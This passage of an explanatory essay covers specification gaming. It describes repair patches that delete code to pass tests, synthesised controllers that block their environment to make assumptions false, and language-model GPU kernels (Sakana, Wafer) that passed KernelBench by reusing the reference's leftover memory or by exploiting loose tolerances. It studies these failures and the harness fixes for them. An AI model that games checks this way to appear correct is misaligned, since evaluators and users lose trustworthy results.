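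The argument is sound for cases like these, where someone has checked the effects of the deletion. It does little to support the 2012 total, because most of the 414 patches failed the tests used to accept them, and removing libtiff's overflow check opened a security hole.

### Forbidding suspicious edits

One remedy leaves the tests alone and restricts the patches. In 2016, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, looked through plausible but wrong patches for features that correct ones almost never had. They turned these into seven rules for what a patch may not do:

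- delete a return, an exit, an assertion or a call that reports an error
- delete an if-statement, a switch or a loop
- delete the only statement in a block
- delete an assignment to a variable that a following if-statement tests
- delete the update of a loop counter
- insert an early return or jump
- insert a condition that is always true or always false

The last rule covers patches that disable code without deleting it. SPR, one of Long and Rinard's tools, works largely by changing conditions. In one patch it added `&& !(1)` to a condition, which makes the condition always false, so the guarded code never runs. Such conditions appeared in 39% of SPR's wrong patches, and a ban on deleting statements would have missed them.

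Tan and colleagues added the rules to SPR and to GenProg with AE's fixed search order, and tested both on 86 bugs. The number of correct patches barely changed, going from three to two for GenProg and from 12 to 13 for SPR. The number of bugs with only wrong patches fell from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. When the first deletion broke a rule, the search usually found another wrong patch that the rules allowed.

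The rules did help in other ways. The new patches removed less code and were more often in the right place. When a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made GenProg about 1.4 times as fast and SPR about 1.7 times as fast. SPR can offer several patches for one bug, and on one set of programs the rules cut its total from 87 to 54, removing only wrong patches. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar effect for a Java version of GenProg, where plausible patches for 14 bugs fell from 67 to 29. Tan and colleagues present the rules as a way to give programmers better hints, not as a substitute for a better specification, and their results support that claim.

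### Generating more tests

A program can generate new test inputs cheaply, but it usually doesn't know the right outputs. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, avoid this problem with two requirements that hold for any input: the program should not crash, and it should not misuse memory. Their tool, Opad, makes new inputs by randomly altering existing ones, a technique called fuzzing. It runs the program before and after the patch, with Valgrind watching for memory errors, and computes

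O(patch) = number of tests that the original program passes and the patched program fails

For memory errors, a test counts toward O if the patched program has more of them than the original or leaks more memory. Opad rejects a patch if O is above zero. It compares the two versions because a large program has other bugs, and it shouldn't reject a correct patch for leaving them unfixed.

On 45 bugs, Opad generated between 452 and 31,904 new tests per bug and rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%). This raised SPR's total of correct repairs from 11 to 12. The gain is small because a search stops at the first patch that passes, so it reaches a correct patch only if the search space contains one and Opad rejects every wrong patch that comes before it.

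Opad's two requirements detect some deletions better than others. If a patch deletes an initialisation or the code that frees memory, Valgrind can report the resulting memory error. But when a patch removes a feature, the program does less and has fewer chances to crash, so O can stay at zero. The definition also ignores any test that the original program failed, so Opad can catch faults that a patch introduces but not an incomplete repair.

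*Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) describes Fix2Fit, which searches for patches and tests together. Its fuzzer prioritises inputs on which the remaining patches behave differently, and Fix2Fit discards any patch that crashes on them. Sanitizers help by turning silent memory errors into visible crashes, although they miss some kinds of undefined behaviour. The method suits bugs whose only symptom is a crash, which are common in security work. Like Opad, it cannot reject a patch that avoids the crash by giving a wrong answer.

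*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presents DiffTGen, a tool that looks for inputs on which a patch changes the program's behaviour. It exposed 39 of 79 Java patches that were probably wrong. But as Yang and colleagues point out, to judge whether the new behaviour is wrong, DiffTGen takes the expected outputs from a correctly repaired program, which nobody has when the bug is still open.

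Changing the search method doesn't remove the problem either. Some repair tools analyse the program with logic and use a solver to construct a patch, which is guaranteed only to pass the tests. Le, Thung and colleagues found that these tools overfit too.

### Patches written by language models

Unlike GenProg, language models can write code that doesn't already appear in the program, but people still usually use tests to judge their patches. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's tests on the model's patch. The tests that determine the result are held out, meaning the model doesn't see them.

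Two studies from 2025 found that wrong patches can pass even when nothing has tampered with the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu found that SWE-bench ran only the test files the developers had changed along with their repair, and that some patches counted as solutions failed other tests in the same project. *UTBoost*, by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, used a language model to write additional tests and found hundreds of wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted, enough to change the rankings.

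Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people had checked for fairness. In February 2026 it said that this subset had lost its value too, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This complicates the advice to add more tests, because a test based on one developer's repair may reject a different repair that is just as good. Le Goues and colleagues raised the same objection to comparing patches with the developer's own.

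FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer would presumably reject a patch that deletes a working feature, even if it passed every test. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model.

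## Synthesised controllers that make their own assumptions false

Most of the programs discussed so far read an input, produce a result and stop. A controller for a robot or a circuit keeps running, and its outputs affect the inputs it receives next. In reactive synthesis, engineers specify what the controller should do in a logical formula, and a tool constructs the controller from it. The formula usually has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then these guarantees hold", where the environment is everything outside the controller. A controller can satisfy this formula either by meeting the guarantees or by making an assumption false.

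### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis treats the problem as a game between the environment and the system, which is the controller. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, such as whether a door is open. The system then chooses the outputs, such as where a robot moves. The game can go on forever, and the sequence of all these choices is a run. The system wins a run if

Assumptions(run) → Guarantees(run)

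The tool looks for a strategy (a rule for choosing outputs) that wins whatever the environment does. If one exists, the specification is realisable. The formula resembles Pre(x) → Post(x, p(x)) for ordinary programs, but in that case x is normally fixed before p starts. A controller's run includes its outputs, so the controller can influence whether the assumptions hold.

In the examples below, □p means that p is always true, and □◇p means that p is true infinitely often. A prime marks a value in the next round, so open′ means that the door will be open then.

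Synthesis from unrestricted formulas of this kind can take time that is doubly exponential in their length. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, which is much faster to solve. A GR(1) specification gives each player starting conditions, safety rules of the form □(…), and goals of the form □◇(…). The safety rules determine which moves are legal, and a player with no legal move loses. If play continues forever, the system wins under the condition that *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) gives as

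(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

where the a's are the environment's goals and the g's are the system's.

### The robot at the door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that should patrol two rooms with a door between them. It can't do this if the door stays closed forever, so the specification needs an assumption about the door. Suppose it has two:

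- □◇open: the door is open again and again.
- □(beside ∧ ¬open → ¬open′): a closed door doesn't open while the robot is standing just inside it.

The guarantees are that the robot visits room 1 again and again, and room 2 again and again. The game can go like this:

1. The robot starts in room 1 with the door closed. The environment leaves the door closed for now, and the robot moves to the spot just inside it.
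2. The environment may not open the door, because the robot is beside it. The robot stays where it is.
3. Every later round is the same. The door never opens, so □◇open is false and the whole implication is true, although the robot never reaches room 2.

If the environment opened the door in round 2, it would break the safety rule and lose at once. Either way, the specification requires nothing more of the robot, just as C requires nothing of a compiler when a program's behaviour is undefined. But unlike a compiler, which exploits a fault already in the program, this robot causes the assumption to fail.

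Ehlers and colleagues got the same behaviour from slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. They specified a robot that patrols between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid, which it shares with a moving obstacle. They assumed that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two have been next to each other for a long time. When the obstacle stood in a corner, the robot went to its goal only if it was already very close. Otherwise it moved to trap the obstacle there, so that the obstacle could never move away.

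Obstruction is a side effect of how the algorithm builds a strategy. It finds winning positions in stages and gives priority to moves found early, which ensures progress. A position that leaves the environment without a legal move counts as won in the first stage, so, as with the empty-list sort, the algorithm may find this easier way to satisfy the check before it finds a route to the goal. It also lets the system wait for an environment goal without checking whether the system itself is preventing that goal.

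This has happened on a physical robot too. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) assumed that the forklift's station sensor reading would not change while the forklift was stopped, and that if the forklift drove forward, it would eventually leave the station. The synthesised controller drove forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped forever. Under the first assumption, the sensor reading then couldn't change, so the second assumption failed.

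Maoz and Ringert found the cause by tracing each transition in the 80-state controller back to the part of the specification that explained it. The final controllers had about 3,000 states, too many for them to inspect by hand.

### Four goals for a controller

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. They propose four goals for a better controller:

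- Be correct: meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no strategy can force the guarantees in every case, keep trying in case the environment is less hostile than it could be.
- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

Ordinary synthesis pursues only the first. A controller loses only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, and the other three combinations count as equally good.

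GR(1) is a little stricter because the system must obey its own safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its safety rules. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that grants requests, assuming that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before it gets a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can make only one request, so the first assumption fails. GR(1) rules this out when the guarantee is "grant every request in the next round", because the missing grant breaks a safety rule immediately. But if the guarantee is "grant every request eventually", no single round breaks it, so the system can still satisfy the specification by never granting anything.

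Laziness is a separate problem, as shown by a second version of the forklift that ran continuously and had less reliable sensor readings. Once, the sensor wrongly reported a station and the forklift stopped. The next reading showed no station, which violated the assumption about stopped forklifts, and the forklift kept stopping in an endless loop. Another time, unstable distance readings violated an assumption about how many obstacles the forklift would meet, and it stopped avoiding obstacles. The controller had not caused either violation, so a more cooperative one would not have helped. *INPROVF* (2025) addresses violations at run time by using language models to repair the robot's controller.

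None of the 11 approaches that Bloem and colleagues reviewed met all four goals. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, a follow-up by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, addresses all four by ranking levels of cooperation. Its controllers start at the highest level they can achieve and move up when the environment's behaviour allows.

Some levels have no obvious order. In one example, an IT company must repair or replace a customer's computer, on the assumption that any traffic blockade eventually clears. The company could keep delivering new computers while blocking the road itself, which meets the guarantee unconditionally but breaks the assumption. Or it could leave the road open and send a technician, which relies on the assumption but doesn't interfere with it. The ranking doesn't order these two strategies, so the user must choose. In theory the method is no slower than ordinary synthesis from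 unrestricted formulas, but Ehlers and colleagues say that is already too slow for robotics.

### Testing whether a specification permits the trick

A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains and uses the test for this. The test removes the system's safety rules and replaces its goals with □◇false, which cannot be satisfied, so the system can win only by making an assumption false. If the system has a winning strategy from any position that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. The door specification fails the test because a robot beside the closed door has such a strategy.

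Maoz and Ringert (*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, 2016) applied their version of the test to 79 specifications and found the fault was common. Their tool also computes a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that together let the system force a violation. The tools for *Spectra* (2019), a specification language, highlight the core in the editor and can produce a strategy that shows how the system forces the violation.

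A failed test doesn't prove that the synthesised controller will misbehave, so the engineer still has to decide whether the failure reveals a real fault. The test described by Conner and colleagues drops the system's safety rules, so it can flag a specification in which those rules would have prevented the trick. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) adds that forcing a violation is sometimes intended, for instance after the environment has supplied an input that is impossible in reality but was not explicitly excluded.

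A similar guideline requires that the environment be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. A tool can check this by swapping the players' roles and testing whether the environment has a winning strategy. If the environment has one, no correct controller has to rely on obstruction, and none can prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions from the start. Bloem and colleagues call the condition "rather strong" in their 2014 review. Two robots that share a narrow passage would fail it because each can block the other, even if they could easily take turns.

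Another approach is to compute the assumptions instead of writing them by hand. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from guarantees that no system can enforce and look for the weakest assumption on the environment that makes them achievable. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fairness conditions is computationally hard, so their algorithm finds a set that would no longer be sufficient if any single condition were removed.

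### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

Another approach keeps the specification unchanged but restricts the strategy. Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if, at every point in every run, the environment can still satisfy all the assumptions. Their version of the algorithm first deletes any system move that would leave the environment without a legal reply. It then keeps only positions from which the environment can still reach each of its goals. The robot may stand beside the door for a while, but it must eventually allow the door to open.

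Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an algorithm for a very similar condition, which they call non-conflicting. They illustrate it with a maze of three columns and two rows, connected only in the middle column. A robot starts at the bottom right and should keep visiting that corner and the top left. The obstacle is another robot, which starts at the bottom left and is assumed to keep visiting that corner and the top right.

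With the standard algorithm, slugs produced a robot that waits while the obstacle passes through the middle to the top row. The robot then moves to the bottom left, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and stays there forever. If the obstacle is slow to leave its starting corner, the robot stops in the bottom middle cell and traps the obstacle in that corner. The non-conflicting robot also moves to the middle once the obstacle is in the top row, but it waits there until the obstacle reaches the top right. It then goes up and across to its own goal at the top left.

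The standard algorithm uses three nested fixed points. A fixed point here is a set of positions that the algorithm enlarges or shrinks until it stops changing. The outermost contains positions from which the system can keep winning, the middle one measures progress towards the next goal, and the innermost contains positions where the system may wait. The new algorithm adds a fourth, which in effect checks that there is a way out of the waiting positions. In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps still grows with the square of the number of positions, as before. Actual running times were longer:

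| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

Every standard controller in the table won by blocking the obstacle, so its smaller size and shorter running time have no practical value. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could no longer block it. On the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then took 37 seconds and the new one took 163. On the 63 × 2 maze, the times were 2 and 54 seconds, so the new algorithm can be much slower even when both return useful controllers.

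The earlier method of Ehlers and colleagues was also slower than standard synthesis. On a 32 × 32 maze with about two million positions, total time rose from 28 to 464 seconds and memory use from 205 to 590 megabytes. Since an engineer can run the synthesis once and use the controller many times, the extra time and memory seem acceptable for problems of that size.

A more serious limitation is that both conditions require only that a way out exists. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the environment may be unable to take it. Suppose the obstacle has to return to the bottom left to recharge its battery before it can go to the top right. The non-conflicting robot waiting in the middle would block its way back. The specification doesn't mention the battery, so the algorithm can't take it into account.

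When no cooperative controller exists from the starting position, Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary controller and switching to a cooperative one if the game reaches a position that allows it. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification allows it. It also gives a faster way to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

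### Vacuity in specifications and in controllers

Vacuity detection looks for requirements that hold for trivial reasons or have no effect. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) searched specifications for parts that could be removed without changing the specification's meaning. Such parts were common in published benchmarks, and removing them sometimes made synthesis much faster. Spectra also highlights assumptions that are trivially true or false. A trivially false assumption is like a sorting routine's precondition with its length bounds swapped, which no input can satisfy.

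Neither check would flag the door specification, because each of its assumptions can be true and each affects which runs are acceptable. The guarantee becomes vacuous only when a particular controller keeps the door shut, so finding the fault this way means examining the controller.

Conner and colleagues do this in a system that builds controllers for robots, including a small quadcopter. Their auditor searches each finished strategy for places where it gets stuck and for traps from which it can no longer reach the designer's goal. The robot at the door is in such a trap, because no legal move by the door lets it into room 2. If the auditor confirms a fault, the system does not build the controller. The well-separation test is optional and produces only a warning.

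Conner and colleagues compared several ways of writing specifications for robots that retry failed actions. One relied on a fairness assumption about retries and recorded which actions were unfinished. Some specifications written this way were realisable but produced strategies that entered endless cycles from which the goal was unreachable. Only one formulation gave usable controllers in all six comparisons. They acknowledge that the audit is weaker than non-conflicting synthesis, because it doesn't establish that the environment can always still meet its assumptions.

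### Can an engineer list the exceptions?

The obvious repair for the door is an exception that lets it stay closed while the robot stands beside it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, so listing them defeats the purpose of synthesis. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* similarly calls it an "undue burden" to make users specify the right response to every possible behaviour of the environment.

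A small example in the appendix by Ehlers and colleagues strengthens the objection. A system controls a counter that holds a number from 0 to 3, starts at 2 and can change by at most 1 per step. The system must keep returning the counter to 0, on the assumption that the counter also keeps returning to 3. It can win by leaving the counter at 2 forever, which makes the assumption false.

If the engineer forbids staying at 2, the system can alternate between 1 and 2 and still never reach 3. Forbidding the step from 1 to 2 would stop this, but then the counter could never return to 3 after reaching 0. Forbidding the step from 2 to 1 would make 0 unreachable. Adding the assumption to the list of guarantees doesn't work either, because a system that never reaches 3 still makes the "if" part false.

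Well-separation only partly answers the objection. The test finds the problem automatically and the core shows which assumptions are involved, but the engineer still has to write the correction. Maoz and Ringert fixed the forklift fault by changing one assumption, but the counter shows that a suitable extra rule can be hard to find even with four positions.

Cooperative and non-conflicting synthesis are better because they replace the list with one general condition, that the assumption must remain achievable. In the example with the counter, the environment makes no choices, so a controller has only one run. To meet the condition, that run has to reach 3 again and again, which means the system has to reach 0 as well. Majumdar and colleagues show that no GR(1) formula can express this condition in general. The condition depends on which other runs are still possible, but a formula is evaluated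 on one run at a time.

This remedy is still not standard in new synthesis methods. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025) refers to controllers that win only by falsifying the assumptions as a "well-known problem" and leaves a solution to future work.

None of these methods can check whether an assumption holds in the real world. An early forklift specification assumed that turning would always clear the distance sensor. Maoz and Ringert inspected the resulting controller and found nothing wrong with it. When they ran it, the forklift drove into a corner of the room, turned to face the other wall, and stopped.

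## GPU kernels that passed while reading leftover memory

A program under test can affect its own check because the two often share memory. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). In two incidents, in 2025 and 2026, language models wrote kernels that passed a correctness check because of data that happened to be in memory. The kernels seemed extremely fast because they did little of the work.

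### How a harness checks a kernel

Both incidents involved *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each task comes with a working PyTorch program as the reference, and the language model has to write a kernel that gives the same results faster. The harness checks it in five steps:

1. Generate random inputs of the size that the task prescribes.
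2. Run the reference and keep its output.
3. Run the candidate kernel on the same inputs.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat until the candidate has passed on five sets of inputs.
5. Time both programs over repeated runs. The ratio of the times is the speed-up.

The comparison can't demand exact equality, because computers round the result of each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference, so the harness has to allow small differences. It uses PyTorch's `allclose` function, which accepts a pair of numbers x and y if, in the notation of *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026),

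|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

The atol term is a fixed allowance, and the rtol allowance grows with the size of y. KernelBench originally set the tolerance at 0.01, according to *The FM Agent* (2025). A fixed allowance of 0.01 is strict for outputs in the hundreds but meaningless if all the outputs are below 0.01.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. As Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a language model first translates the PyTorch program into a working kernel, and an evolutionary search then tries to make it faster. In each of ten generations, a group of models proposes four kernels and the harness tests them. Later prompts include up to five of the correct kernels found so far, sorted from slowest to fastest.

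On the project page, Lange and colleagues claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speed-up was 1.52 times over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch.

The Twitter user @main_horse tested the published kernels and found one that passed only when the PyTorch reference ran first. Otherwise, its output was wrong.

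The explanation lies in how PyTorch manages memory. Requesting memory from the GPU's driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps a pool of blocks and reuses them. It doesn't erase a block when it returns it to the pool, and the next request for the same amount of memory often gets the same block. A kernel's output array typically comes from `torch.empty`, which reserves a block without writing anything to it. A kernel can therefore pass as follows:

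1. The reference computes the answer.
2. PyTorch returns a block containing that answer to the pool.
3. The candidate requests an output array of the same size and gets that block.
4. The candidate writes nothing, or fills in only part of the array, and returns it.
5. The harness finds that the two outputs match.

The harness keeps the reference's final output for the comparison, so the block in step 2 must hold another copy of the answer, which can be an intermediate result. Suppose the reference multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then zeroes everything above the diagonal. The product is already lower triangular, so the intermediate result equals the answer, and PyTorch can reuse that result's block as soon as the second operation finishes.

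Real GPU kernels have used the same exploit as the C routine that passed as a sorting program by returning memory it never wrote. Testing on new random inputs doesn't prevent this, because the reference implementation runs on them first and leaves the correct output in memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common exploits.

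Sakana published a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and could also exploit the tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised to revise the paper. Sakana wrote in the statement that the exploit worked "in a number of cases", but in the amended paper it wrote "a small percentage of cases".

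Halfacree's original article, published before the correction, mentions that Sakana had discarded some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The company had apparently caught one form of the exploit but missed another. For the two operations with the most striking claims, the amended paper reduces the speed-ups from 381 and 147 to 4.13 and 4.51.

### The hardened benchmark

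In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues presented a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they excluded tasks with known weaknesses, the average fell to 1.49×.

They excluded a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed with the input or the random seed, or were nearly uniform along some dimension. They also used a language model to find reference implementations that did unnecessary work. Their lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks, most of them listed only because the reference did unnecessary work.

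Two of their examples involve no leftover memory. In one, the task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The reference did not take advantage of this, and a kernel that scaled the rows was 51 times as fast. That kernel does the whole task, so the speed-up is real, but it mostly reflects how slow the reference was.

The other kernel was 124 times as fast on a task that includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The list in this task has only one element, so the softmax always gives 1, and the steps after it turn that 1 into another fixed number. The correct output is therefore always the same constant, which is a fault in the task. The kernel's code contains loops for the slow convolution that comes before the softmax, but it doesn't use their result and just writes out the constant. A compiler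 may delete such loops, as it did in the Fermat experiment.

Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes, starting weights and random seeds, and sets both tolerances to 0.00001. It measures speed in more than one way and includes the backward pass, which calculates the gradients used in training. These changes expose kernels that work only for one configuration, but they would not by themselves expose a kernel that returns the answer the reference left in memory, because that answer is correct for every size and seed.

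*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-examined Sakana's published archive. For each of 59 tasks, a language model reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if it found cheating or only calls to PyTorch's library. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speed-up of 1.13. The review used Sakana's timings and did not run the kernels, so some of the accepted ones may also be wrong.

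### Wafer's 104-fold speed-up

Wafer, a firm that uses language models to write kernels, describes a different fault in its *Case Study* (2026). The firm's agent wrote a kernel for AMD's MI300X processor that combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets some values to zero at random), and a softmax over 16,384 classes. KernelBench's harness measured the kernel at 104.89 times the speed of PyTorch.

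GPU threads work in groups, and each group shares a small, fast memory, which is limited to 65,536 bytes on the MI300X. The kernel stored a row of 16,384 numbers at 4 bytes each, which filled this memory. It also declared two arrays of 32 numbers each for finding the row's maximum and sum, which added 256 bytes and brought the total to 65,792. Version 6 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, launched the kernel anyway, and it finished in 0.020 milliseconds and returned garbage.

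The garbage passed because the tolerance was much larger than the correct values. The 16,384 outputs in a row add up to 1, so their average is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. Wafer's harness set both atol and rtol to 0.001. If the true values are nearly uniform, an output of all zeros is off by about 0.00006 everywhere and passes, as would any garbage between 0 and 0.001. All zeros would fail only if some true value exceeded 0.001, about 16 times the average.

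Wafer noticed the kernel because its speed looked impossible. The matrix multiplication takes 128 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 34 billion, multiply-adds. Wafer divided this by the kernel's runtime of 0.020 milliseconds to get 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, and called this roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak for 32-bit arithmetic.

That ratio is wrong. AMD gives the peak as 163.4 trillion operations per second, so Wafer's figure is about 10 times the peak. Published peaks normally count multiplications and additions separately, which doubles the ratio to about 21. The speed is still impossible, because just reading the weight matrix would take longer than the kernel's reported run. The matrix is 1.07 gigabytes, and reading it once at AMD's peak memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second takes 0.20 milliseconds, ten times as long as the run.

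The overflow doesn't fully explain this speed. The two small arrays affect only the softmax, so a kernel that otherwise ran normally would still have done the multiplication. More likely, the kernel stopped early or never properly started, and the harness read whatever was in the output array. Wafer also describes this kind of fault as a "silent kernel failure" in the error message for its new check.

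### What each fix catches

The two incidents need different checks, and none of the fixes below reliably catches everything. The last column covers a kernel that writes zeros, by design or by accident, as the result of a large softmax.

| Fix | Leftover correct answer (Sakana) | Garbage from the oversized kernel (Wafer) | Zeros written for a large softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate before the reference | Yes | No | No |
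| Fill free memory with invalid values | Yes | If the output stays unwritten | No |
| Require identical repeats | Sometimes | Yes, in Wafer's test | No |
| Use a stricter runtime | No | Yes | No |
| Scale the tolerance to the output | No | Usually | Yes |

**Running in a different order** guards against leftover answers only if the inputs are new. If the reference has already run on the same inputs in an earlier round, its answer may still be in memory.

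The value used to clear memory matters. Zeros would have passed Wafer's tolerance, and they can also hide real bugs. *Racer* (2026), which presents a tool for checking kernels symbolically, describes a kernel that adds partial sums to an output cell without first setting the cell to zero. This kernel gives the right answer in a harness that clears memory to zero, but it can fail in real use. NaN ("not a number") is a better filler because it spreads through later arithmetic and fails the comparison.

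Wafer took the milder step of calling PyTorch's `empty_cache` between timing runs. This returns unused blocks to the driver and makes a kernel less likely to get the same stale data each time, but it doesn't overwrite anything. Even filling the GPU's main memory doesn't overwrite shared memory.

Wafer's harness already ran each kernel several times to detect timing tricks, but discarded the outputs. It now requires the outputs to match bit for bit, and this check rejected the faulty kernel even on ROCm 6.4. *AutoKernel* (2026) similarly requires identical outputs from three runs. A kernel that returns a leftover answer can still pass if each run gets a memory block with the same contents.

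Wrong results can also be repeatable. In an example from *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 elements. On three generations of NVIDIA hardware, the reads past the end returned zeros without a crash, and NVIDIA's checking tool may miss such errors. The repeatability check can also reject correct kernels, because when many threads add to the same total, the order of the additions can vary between runs, and so can the rounding.

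The stricter ROCm 7 runtime won't launch a kernel that requests too much shared memory, so Wafer's kernel crashes immediately. Wafer uses ROCm 7 for new evaluations but also added the repeat check so that its protection wouldn't depend on the ROCm version. The size limit doesn't stop a kernel that stays within it but reads memory it never wrote.

**The tolerance has to scale with the output.** Even a low fixed tolerance can accept a kernel that returns all zeros if the correct values are small enough. *The FM Agent* lowered KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is still above the average output of 0.00006 in Wafer's task. Sakana's tolerance of 0.00001 would reject zeros in that task, but not in a softmax over 393,216 classes, where the average output is about 0.0000025.

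*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports a kernel that passed on a softmax of exactly that size after writing only 0.3% of its output. The output rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1, and the apparent speed-up was 283x. KernelBench v0.1 enlarged many tasks to make their timings more reliable, but enlarging a softmax makes its outputs even smaller.

A relative test avoids the problem. For example, a harness can require

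‖x − y‖ ≤ ε · ‖y‖

where y is the reference's whole output, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and ε is a small fraction such as 0.001. An output of zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. The weakness is that a few badly wrong entries can disappear in a large total, so the harness should also check the largest individual error. And no tolerance can reject a leftover answer that is exactly right.

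*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that the choice of tolerance matters less than what the harness tests. Among other tests, it proposes putting a NaN in the input. If the reference then returns NaN and the candidate returns an ordinary number, the candidate is wrong under any tolerance. This would expose a kernel that always writes zeros. It could still miss a kernel that returns the reference's leftover output, because a reference that runs first leaves its NaNs in memory too.

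*Introducing KernelArena* (Arellano, 2026) describes a stricter check that Wafer adopted for a new set of six tasks, which requires the output to match the reference bit for bit. This removes the tolerance, but on many other tasks it would reject correct kernels that round differently.

Comparing the measured time with the hardware's limits would have caught Wafer's kernel without examining its output. At AMD's peak rate, the arithmetic alone takes at least 0.42 milliseconds. The Stanford group recommends this comparison for all KernelBench results. However, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* found that its automated version of the check rarely flagged a kernel, because most cheating kernels were still slower than the physical limit.

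### Is an accidental overflow reward hacking?

Wafer describes its kernel as reward hacking. The definitions in *EvilGenie* (2025) and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* support this description, because they depend on what the designer wanted and don't require that the agent intended to cheat.

Still, the code that Wafer published looks like an honest attempt. It contains the multiplication, the dropout and the softmax, and the two extra arrays have an obvious purpose. A programmer who has just filled the memory exactly can easily exceed the limit by 256 bytes. There is no sign in the code that the model knew that the kernel would fail silently or that the tolerance would hide the failure. Human programmers make such mistakes too, and *Racer* tested 23 GPU libraries and found 76 previously unknown bugs.

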